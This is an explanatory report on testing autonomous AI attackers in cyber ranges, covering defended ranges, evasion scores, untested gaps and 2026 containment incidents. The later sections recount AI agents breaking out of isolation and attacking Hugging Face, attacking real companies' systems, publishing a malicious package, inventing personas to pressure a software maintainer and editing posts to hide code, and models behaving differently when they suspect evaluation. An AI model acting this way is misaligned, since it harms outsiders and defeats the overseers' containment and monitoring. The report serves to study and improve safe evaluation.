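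Defenders that covered every machine stopped the attacker completely, and a single defender in control of the whole network cost only $1.31 to $6.41 per run. The two models took 3 to 15 minutes to secure the machines, while an attacker facing no defender took 22 minutes to capture its first flag on the large network and 29 on the small one. The defenders won mostly by securing the network early, so these runs provide little evidence of whether they could have caught an attacker already inside.

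The defenders may also have closed the network to everyone else. On the large network, their firewall rules left "every server unreachable", in the paper's words. In one of the single-defender runs, the defender locked itself out of a web server and made the server unreachable. The attacker captured two fewer flags than without a defender, so the outage counted as a partial success for the defender.

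The researchers did not measure whether ordinary users could still work. A program that disconnected all 30 machines would also have lost no flags. Cyber Czech, by contrast, took points from teams whose services went down, and the Swedish experiment penalised defenders for disabling machines. Under similar rules, the perfect scores on MHBench might have been poor. The tie between Opus 4.6 and the much smaller alias2-mini is also weak evidence that they defend equally well, since blocking nearly all traffic takes little judgment.

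### Mixed results on professional ranges

CYBER RANGES provided two harder networks from its professional exercises. The enterprise range models a technology company with about 20 machines. The military range models a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Success here meant taking full control of machines.

| Range and defender | Machines taken over | Length of run | First detection | Attacker contained |
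|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, none | 11 of 13 found | 4 h 11 min | – | – |
| Enterprise, Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 hours | Never |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min | About 20 minutes | Never |
| Military, none | 16, including one outside the original plan | About 48 hours in total | – | – |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes | After 48 minutes |
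| Military, alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min | Never | Never |

On the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every password in the company's main account system and blocked the attacker's address after 6,192 login attempts. But it left default passwords on the monitoring tools. Their logs contained the commands that changed the other passwords, so the attacker could read an administrator's new password there. The defence roughly tripled the length of the attack and halved the damage, but the attacker still gained control of the account system.

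The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker in 20 minutes rather than two hours, which the paper describes as ten times faster, although it is six times. The attacker still did as well as it had with no defender, because the defender changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine after four hours.

The two zeros on the military range are weaker evidence of good defense than they seem. Opus 4.6 detected and blocked the attacker. But alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack, which failed because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place. Since a defender that missed the whole attack also got a perfect zero, the score doesn't measure how much Opus 4.6 contributed.

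The runs also differed in length. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the undefended military range, and it held only three machines after the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The researchers stopped the defended runs after less than seven hours, when the attacker was making no progress. They ran each combination of range and defender only once, so luck could explain much of the difference.

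Two further problems affect how well the results generalize. The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but it was noisy, so they think the tests probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a better attacker. In an early experiment, the attacker also read the defender's instructions, including its passwords, on a machine they shared, so the researchers moved the two agents to separate machines. Adding an AI defender to a range gives the attacker a new target, because the defender holds valuable secrets.

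### The headline figures and who benefits

The paper's summary gives attackers' success rates as 41 to 100 percent on static ranges and 0 to 55 percent against defenders. The rates against defenders do not match the paper's tables. Against a lone defender, the attacker captured 67 percent of the flags on the small MHBench network and 60 to 70 percent on the large one. Against alias2-mini on the enterprise range, it took 11 of the 13 machines it had found, or about 85 percent. The 55 percent figure probably comes from dividing the 6 machines lost with the Opus 4.6 defender by the 11 lost without one.

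The paper declares no competing interests, but its authors include the chief executives of Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES. Alias Robotics makes both the scaffold and alias2-mini, and CYBER RANGES sells the kind of range the paper recommends. Alias Robotics' press release, *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), presents the results as validation of a new model for national cyber defence.

Alias Robotics' article *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* recommends alias2-mini to defence ministries and praises its speed on MHBench. It describes how the Opus 4.6 defender lost the enterprise range but omits alias2-mini's worse result there. The paper reports both failures in detail, so its tables are a better guide than its summary or the company's marketing.

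A follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (2026), keeps the 30-minute head start and Opus 4.6 as the attacker, but gives the attacker five profiles and varies the defender's model. It also records what first revealed the attacker, such as a network scan or an unusual login.

### Honeypots and warning signs in AgentCyberRange

In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues also defended some networks with anti-virus software and others with honeypots. A honeypot is a fake service that staff have no reason to use, so any contact with it is a strong sign of an intruder. In some networks, a simulated defender reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The intended attack on four of the eight networks includes techniques for getting past defences.

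The agents coped better with defenses that blocked them than with ones that monitored them. When anti-virus software removed an agent's means of access, the agent could often regain access quickly. But agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed them to a real security team. Liu and colleagues do not say how often this happened or which models did it most.

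The main score counts captured machines. Unless a defender reacts, an agent that captures ten machines and triggers five honeypots scores the same as one that captures ten without triggering any. The honeypot findings are therefore evidence of a weakness that the benchmark's ranking of models largely does not reflect.

### Evasion in Irregular's assessment

Irregular has scored evasion separately. Its September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra, carried out with OpenAI, includes 22 narrow tasks in three areas.

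| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It averaged 100 percent in network attacks and in exploiting flaws, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks.

Evasion generally means keeping defences from detecting or blocking an attack. Irregular's assessment does not describe what each task required. The tasks might test whether an agent can get past protection on one machine, avoid alerts in a monitoring system, or both. A company would draw different conclusions from each.

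The flat score suggests that evasion did not improve along with the model's other abilities, but it could also come from the choice of tasks. If about half the tasks were easy and the rest far too hard, both models would score around 50 percent even if one were better at evasion.

The 52 percent figure also doesn't mean that the model could stay hidden in half of all attacks. If each of the four machines on the company network's planted path were a separate test that the attacker passed 52 percent of the time, it would get through all four unnoticed in only about 7 percent of its attempts (0.52⁴).

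On Irregular's harder tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent on long attack scenarios, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34. Irregular nevertheless concluded that these abilities were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets.

### What a defended range should measure

These tests suggest four measures that a defended range needs in addition to the attacker's usual score.

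| Measure | How to record it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the attacker's first action to the first alert that the defender treats as an attack | Whether the defender noticed at all |
| Alerts per stage | Count alerts separately for each machine on the attack path | Where the attacker is noisiest |
| Objective reached before response | Share of runs in which the attacker finishes before containment | Whether detection came early enough to matter |
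| Service kept running | Share of normal tasks that succeed, compared with a run with no attacker or defender | Whether the defender protected the network or shut it down |

On the company network, a program could load the website every minute and open the payroll file from the clerk's account every hour. If a defender disconnected all five machines, that would stop the attacker, but it would also make both tasks fail.

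Evaluators also need runs with a defender that does nothing, to measure how often the attacker fails without interference, and runs without an attacker, to count false alarms. The CAGE challenges keep their scripted attackers fixed so that they can compare defenders, and tests of attackers likewise need to use the same version of the defender every time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defended ranges will remain difficult because better models improve both sides. But if both sides change at once, a much stronger attacker could get the same score as a weaker one.

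### When a faster attacker beats a quieter one

An attacker does not have to stay hidden to succeed. AISI says that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and response, in a passage that Mathur quotes. In its simplest form, the attacker wins if

time to objective < time to detection + time to respond

Suppose two agents attack the company network, and the defender needs an hour after the first alert to investigate and cut the attacker off. The first two rows show what would happen if nobody responded.

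| | Fast agent | Quiet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to open the payroll file | 40 minutes | 6 hours |
| Alerts raised along the way | 30 | 2 |
| First alert | After 5 minutes | After 4 hours |
| Defender cuts off access | After 1 hour 5 minutes | After 5 hours |
| Result | Attacker opens the file | Attacker fails |

The quiet agent loses even though it is detected later and triggers fewer alerts, because it had two hours of work left when it triggered its first alert, compared with 35 minutes for the fast agent.

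The result depends on how quickly the defender responds. A defender that responded in 20 minutes would stop both agents, but both would succeed if the response took three hours, perhaps because the alert came at night. If evaluators report the time between the first alert and the agent reaching its objective, a company can compare that with its own response time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. If a defender needed one hour to respond after recognising an alert, an attack of that length could finish only if the defender recognised no alert in the first 14.4 hours.

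Detecting an attacker quickly is not enough if the defender responds poorly. On the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker roughly two hours before it lost control of the account system. It had time to change the default passwords on its monitoring tools but never did.

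## What do current ranges still leave untested?

Current ranges test movement through a network and attacks on software fairly well, but they barely test whether an agent could deceive staff, attack cloud services or make good use of a skilled human partner. Some of these gaps make agents look more dangerous than they would be against a real company and others make them look less so, so an evaluator can't correct for them just by lowering the score.

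### What the best ranges cover

The table lists the range with the best public evidence for each ability or condition, or the nearest available test.

| Ability or condition | Best range or nearest test | How well | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access from outside | AgentCyberRange, where agents attack websites and network entry points | Partly | Choosing a target and getting past a well-protected entrance |
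| Deception of staff | CAGE 4, where simulated staff occasionally fall for phishing | Barely | Messages written by the agent, and people who can doubt or report them |
| Cloud identity services | A search for faults in AISI's own cloud platform | Barely | A complete attack that uses such faults |
| Size and clutter of real networks | AgentCyberRange, with 113 decoys and supporting machines across eight networks | Partly | Thousands of machines, and years of forgotten accounts and software |
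| Operations lasting weeks | Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours | Barely | Keeping access after updates and password changes |
| Many agents working together | CAGE 4, with teams of five defenders | Partly for defence, barely for attack | Attackers that share discoveries and divide up the work |
| Industrial equipment | Cooling Tower, which one model finished in 3 of 10 runs | Partly | Defenders, plant operators and a variety of equipment |
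| Unknown flaws | AgentCyberRange, with 18 previously undisclosed web flaws | Fairly well | Results across many widely used products |
| A human working with an agent | Hack The Box's AI Range, which evaluates people and agents side by side | Barely | A comparison of the pair with each working alone |

The long runs on Zero Energy didn't test whether an agent could keep control. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours to gain control, and success required only the password hash. An attacker who wants to spy on a company for weeks has to keep access through software updates, password changes and replaced machines. AgentCyberRange restarts some machines to test whether agents can keep access, but its runs last only two hours.

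The gaps that matter most for predicting real attacks are probably access from outside, cloud identity services, clutter and human help.

### Getting in from outside

An attacker outside the five-machine company network can break into the web server or trick the clerk or the administrator into giving it access. Tricking people is harder to test. Staff who know they are in an exercise may be suspicious of every message. Software can stand in for staff, as in CAGE 4, but then the designer decides how gullible the simulated staff are. An evaluator also can't let an agent practise on strangers. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) discusses an incident in which an agent in one of AISI's tests tried to deceive a real software maintainer.

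Many ranges avoid the problem by giving the agent a connection to the network. As with Zero Energy's router error, the score then overstates the agent's chance of completing a whole attack. A range that added outward-facing machines but no staff would understate that chance, because staff are one of the agent's two ways in.

AISI plans to start some Zero Energy runs outside the network, which would measure technical break-ins. An evaluator could measure deception at a company whose staff agree to receive test messages at unannounced times over six months. An agent would write to half of them and a professional tester to the other half, and a filter would block messages to anyone else. The evaluator would count how many people gave away access and record how soon someone reported a message.

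### Cloud identity services

Zero Energy ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines and had no cloud identity service, which is an outside provider's system for checking who is logging in and what they may open. In many companies, such a service handles much of the account server's work. Help Net Security reports that AISI calls Zero Energy's setup unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud identity providers, managed services and cloud-based security tools.

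Evaluators can't easily copy these services, because the provider runs them on its own machines and shares them among many customers. A range could use a real account with a provider, but the agent would then have to connect to a live service, and AISI kept Zero Energy offline.

Leaving out the cloud could bias a score in either direction. A provider may install updates faster than a small company would, and it can watch for unusual logins across all its customers. But its login page is open to the whole internet, and a customer can choose unsafe settings. Companies often connect the cloud service to their own Active Directory, so an attacker who controls one can sometimes enter the other. In such a company, an attacker with the control that the Astra models gained on Zero Energy might also reach email and cloud storage.

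The closest evidence comes from a two-week exercise in which AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several models to look for unsafe settings in a trial copy of the institute's research platform. The teams found and fixed several real problems. The exercise shows that current models can help find weaknesses in a realistic cloud system, but people took part in the search, and finding an unsafe setting is only the start of an attack.

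For a proper test, a provider could supply a sealed copy of its service. This copy would replace the account server on the company network, and the payroll file would be in cloud storage. The administrator would need a code from a phone as well as a password, so the password on the workstation would no longer be enough to log in.

### Size and clutter

Ranges can reproduce the size of a real network much more easily than the disorder that builds up in it over years, such as accounts of people who have left and servers that nobody remembers. The National Cyber Range could already hold tens of thousands of machines in 2015. But designers tend to include only what they think of, and a copy of a real company's network would contain that company's secrets.

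CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes the US cyber security agency's authorised attack on a critical-infrastructure organisation. The agency's human testers got in through a remote-control program that another firm had left behind after an earlier security assessment. Someone designing a typical company network for a range would be unlikely to include such a program.

Extra machines can waste an agent's effort, as the background machines did in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Neglected machines, however, help an agent by giving it more ways in. If each of 200 neglected machines independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a usable weakness, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

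An evaluator could separate these effects with four versions of the company network: small and well maintained, small and neglected, large and well maintained, and large and neglected. The large versions would have 200 more office computers. The neglected ones would have overdue updates and forgotten accounts, at rates measured in real companies. Running the same agent on all four would show whether neglect helps the agent more than size hinders it.

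### A person working with an agent

Most range scores measure an agent working alone, but a real attacker can step in when the agent gets stuck. Testing agents without human help therefore probably understates the threat, as AISI acknowledged about Zero Energy.

Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that in a contest Hack The Box ran in April 2025, AI teams matched 403 human teams on simple puzzles but did far worse on the final, multi-step ones. At that time, a person might therefore have helped the AI most with planning. The Astra models have since completed long attacks alone, so human help may now matter more for other tasks, such as choosing a target or deciding when to stop.

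People also use models to find flaws. Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said government teams were finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. It is unclear from his remark how much the models contributed and how much was due to the teams' own skill.

A test of how much an agent helps a person would compare a person alone, an agent alone and the two together, with novices and experts in separate groups. It would need many participants, because people differ in skill and can't attack the same network twice without remembering the route. Suppose people succeed in 40 percent of attempts alone and 60 percent with an agent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluator would need about 95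 people in each group. If each person worked for 20 hours, the time AISI estimates an expert needs for The Last Ones, the two groups would work about 3,800 hours in total.

To test whether a human partner raises an agent's success rate, a range must also be hard enough that the agent sometimes fails alone. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in every run on Zero Energy, so a human partner could make it faster but could not raise its success rate.

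### Does a range score predict success against a real organisation?

However many times AISI repeats the Zero Energy test, it can't show how often a model would succeed against real companies, because every run uses the same network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are good evidence that it can reliably take over that network, but they count as only one example when forecasting results on other networks. Twelve successes on 12 different networks would be much more informative, especially if the networks resembled those of real companies.

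In NCSC's response to the results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh cautioned that they do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI's own caveats support him, since the network was small, nobody responded to the attack and the agents started further inside than AISI had planned. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh also said the test network may be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

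Both judgements can be true because they concern different organisations. Suppose an agent attacks 1,000 companies, of which 100 are hardened and have a good security team. If it fails against all 100 but takes over one in ten of the other 900, it has still compromised 90 companies.

The lack of clutter also helps explain how Zero Energy could be easier than a well-run company and harder than a neglected one. Its designers followed many recommended practices and had no old systems to maintain. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (November 2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that can find longstanding weaknesses.

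The NCSC sees many real networks, so its comparison deserves some weight. But "some share" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent, and part of the centre's job is to persuade organisations to improve their security. Haigh's view is a reasonable expert judgement rather than a measured rate.

Even a low success rate could matter, because agents can attack many organisations. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If an agent succeeded against 2 percent of companies, 1,000 attempts would produce about 20 successes. At $168 per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, each success would cost about $8,400. This estimate leaves out the cost of getting in from outside, and failed attempts could cost more than $168 each.

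Safeguards may also protect companies less over time. AISI tested the Astra models with safeguards off. Most customers can't turn them off, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. Haigh expects open models with similar cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading models by four to six months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that lag would put such a model in early 2027. But the estimate comes from earlier models, and the lag could be longer this time.

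To test directly whether range scores predict real-world performance, researchers would compare agents' scores with their results against real organisations that had agreed to take part. The organisations would need to vary in size and security, and researchers would have to record their predictions before the attacks. A range might rank agents correctly even if it greatly overstated their success rates.

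### Evidence from real intrusions

Real intrusions include the conditions that ranges leave out, but public accounts rarely show how much of the work an agent did alone. In one of the better-documented cases, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The company estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each attack. The agent also claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

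This case is useful because Anthropic counted the targets as well as the successes. It is evidence that an agent directed by people can get into some real networks. It is less useful for estimating what an agent could do alone, because people chose the targets and approved key steps.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was not involved, so models weaker than those that solved Zero Energy had already entered a real company's systems. Expert Insights also reports that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed attack on a previously unknown flaw. This is evidence that AI can help with a difficult part of an intrusion, but not that an agent ran the whole campaign.

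In late 2026, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disabled some of its online services for days. Engadget calls it AI-powered, a label that could cover anything from an agent running the intrusion to a person using a model to write code. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC was told of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks may have become more common, but organisations may also have started looking harder for signs of AI.

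Together, these cases are good evidence that attacks using AI can succeed outside artificial networks. They support a forecast that agents will get into some real organisations, but not an estimate of how often, because failed attacks often go unreported and attackers can choose the weakest targets. A planned British law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those reports would be more useful to forecasters if they recorded which stages an agent had completed without human help.

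### When a range becomes too easy

A range is saturated when the best agents succeed so often that it can no longer measure improvement. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models solved it with a perfect score the first time AISI tested them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was tested between 10 and 13 November.

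*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building its own ranges because public hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. Models also improve while a range is being built. ITPro reports that by February 2026, AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling in under five months. At that pace, new models may be able to solve a range when it opens if it took five months to build and its tasks are twice as long as models could manage at the start.

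Evaluators have several ways to make a test informative again.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harder ranges | Room for the strongest agents to fail | Slow to build, and possibly unsolvable |
| Generated ranges | Many networks that no model has seen | Often simple combinations of known flaws |
| Recently discovered flaws | Less help from memorised solutions | Needs constant renewal |
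| Partial scores | Differences between agents that fail | No help when every agent finishes |
| Time or cost to solve | Differences between agents that finish | Depends on the model's price and speed |

Harder ranges come closest to testing what an agent could do to a well-protected company. Buying a range instead of building it can save time. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from SpecterOps, which helped build Zero Energy, lists dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. But if AI developers can train their models on the same scenarios, high scores may partly reflect that training.

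Generated ranges are better for comparing agents across many networks. The system by Jiang and colleagues can produce hundreds of ranges, although many fail its check for a working path. Generated ranges are a weaker substitute for Zero Energy because their planted chains of known flaws don't require an agent to do original research.

Changing the flaws can also make an old test difficult again. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the new ones may be harder.

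Partial scores could show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed, but they would not help with the Astra models, which would get full marks. AISI would first have to choose milestones, such as gaining control of any machine in each section, that don't assume a particular route.

The two Astra models still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra finishing sooner and more cheaply. These figures help estimate what an attack would cost, but they measure skill imperfectly. If OpenAI halved its prices, a run would cost half as much, but the model would be no more capable.

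The most informative next step may be to change Zero Energy one condition at a time. AISI could correct the router error, then turn on the missing Windows protections, then add a security team, and test the same models after each change. A drop in the success rate would show which measure stopped them. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total only about $2,000, but skilled staff would still need time to build and check each new version.

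## How can an autonomous attacker be tested safely?

An evaluator can test an attacking agent safely by cutting it off from every system outside the range, watching it work and stopping the run if it tries to leave. Telling the agent the limits of the test helps, but isn't enough. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real people or organisations. In most cases, the agents used an internet connection that people had left open, on purpose or by mistake.

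### Why a trainee is easier to contain

Containment means keeping an agent's actions inside the range. Ranges for people need it mainly to stop malicious software from spreading. The trainees know they are in an exercise and that breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime, and they can ask an organiser if they are unsure.

An agent has to use its instructions and the output of its commands to work out which systems are part of the exercise. Suppose it can't find the payroll file on the five-machine company network, searches more widely and discovers a real company with the same name. A trainee would probably recognise the coincidence, but an agent may treat the real company as part of the task, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in four runs of one test.

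Realistic details don't help an agent tell where the range ends, because designers include them on purpose. A good imitation of a login page looks much like a real one. Ranges also reward persistence, which can lead an agent to continue past the point where a person would stop. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain money for a phone number that it needed to open an account outside the range. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths the model went to that this was no longer just an exercise.

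Agents can also do a lot before anyone checks on them. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

### How agents reached real systems in 2026

The incidents happened because some agents used internet access that the evaluators had granted, others found a connection that should have been closed, and others broke out of an isolated environment.

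| Test | Cause | What the agents reached | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents broke out | Hugging Face's working systems and accounts on other online services | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfigured isolation | A real company's user database | Anthropic reviewed old runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
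| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfigured isolation | 15 outside systems that installed a malicious package, and one security company's database | The same review |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Misconfigured isolation | One company's internet-facing application | The same review |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Misconfigured isolation | An outside organisation's machine and one person's details | Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an outside investigation |
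| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Access granted on purpose | Open-source developers and other people online | AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic |

OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

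This disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the risk that an agent with an open connection will attack outsiders, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had an open connection.

The first review also missed a group of runs that contained a fourth incident. In a September follow-up, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million records. Software first looked for signs of internet access, then a Claude model examined the 9.2 million flagged records. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

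All four happened in environments built by Irregular, which designs and runs tests for several AI developers. The instructions said the agent had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular also exposed OpenAI's models to the public internet. Irregular told OpenAI it had fixed the problems and added safeguards.

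Testers cannot rely on victims to notice an attack. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. An agent can also cause damage without choosing a victim. Mythos 5 published its package for a fictional company's staff to install, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new software for malicious code. One company's system leaked login details, which the agent used to enter that company's database.

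### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI had a different problem, because it let its agents go online to download tools. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs by seven models. It turned off the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

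In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

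The agents did not try to break out of AISI's virtual machines or attack its internal systems. The isolation protected AISI but did little to protect anyone else, because the agents could reach the internet.

Errors in the task contributed to agents going out of scope. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But the errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed.

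Each of the three causes needs a different remedy. Checking for an open connection before each run would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have helped AISI, which had opened the connection itself. OpenAI's environment might have passed such a check, because the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Only monitoring during the run, with the power to stop it, could have limited the damage in all three cases.

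### What the agents believed

A model's "belief" is hard to determine. An evaluator can read the reasoning the model writes while it works, ask it questions, or change the evidence and see whether the model's behavior changes. These methods can produce different results.

In July, Anthropic concluded, mostly from the models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. It called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation. It now says that the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

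The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

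Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to say the target might be real, raising the share of replays in which it did so from about 11 to 88 percent. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays, roughly the same as before. Only an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet made it abandon the original route in every replay.

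Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it. The table shows how often the model acted against the company when Anthropic replayed the incident with added information.

| Added information | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
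| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. This suggests an evaluator should tell an agent exactly which systems it may attack, as well as whether the environment is simulated. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents included this information.

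A single sentence of instruction at the start of a 30-hour run is weak protection, because its effect can fade quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's limits immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40 percent.

The internal research model recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. That good outcome may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

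These experiments have limits. A replay starts with a record full of harmful actions, which may lead the model to continue them. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. The results suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak. AISI could not say when its agents understood that they were acting against real people.

### Why belief changes the meaning of a score

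The dangerous mistake is for an agent to take the real world for a test. Anthropic suggests that models may do this because much of their training happens in simulated environments, so they may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. Falsely telling an agent that it has no internet access makes the mistake easier, because every real system it finds then seems to be part of the simulation.

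Conversely, scores can be misleading when an agent suspects or knows that it is in a test. A test will overstate the agent's restraint if it behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching, and may understate it if the agent attacks a simulated outsider because it has correctly worked out that the outsider isn't real.

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, OpenAI similarly warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model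 is reliable in other settings.

In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. This is some reassurance about how they would act on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also stated that an environment was simulated when it was not.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the agent's judgement

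AISI set out three changes in August:

- Evaluators must justify internet access for each test instead of treating it as the default, and finer network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring follows each run live and can flag or block out-of-scope actions.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task and limit the possible damage in advance. They also check that the intended route works.

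Live monitoring matters because unsanctioned actions can otherwise go unnoticed for days. In AISI's case, they began on July 25, but general security monitoring did not raise an alert until July 28. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. A monitor built for the test might have raised the alert up to three days earlier.

On October 1, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which described the changes it had made and the work that remained. The later Zero Energy runs used two of these changes, as they were offline and monitored. However, the router error in that range shows that a serious configuration mistake can still get through.

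The third change is harder to make in ranges without a planted path, such as Zero Energy, where the agent's task may be impossible. Those ranges therefore need the strictest isolation.

At the time of its August report, AISI was still checking past tests for similar behavior that nobody had noticed, and it could not say how likely such behavior was in other conditions. It was also arranging an outside review by METR.

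Choosing a monitor is difficult because the agent is supposed to attack. Anthropic tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three, but they would also have blocked the legitimate exercise, flagging many actions before the agent reached the internet. A second safeguard, which checks each action of Anthropic's coding agent, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

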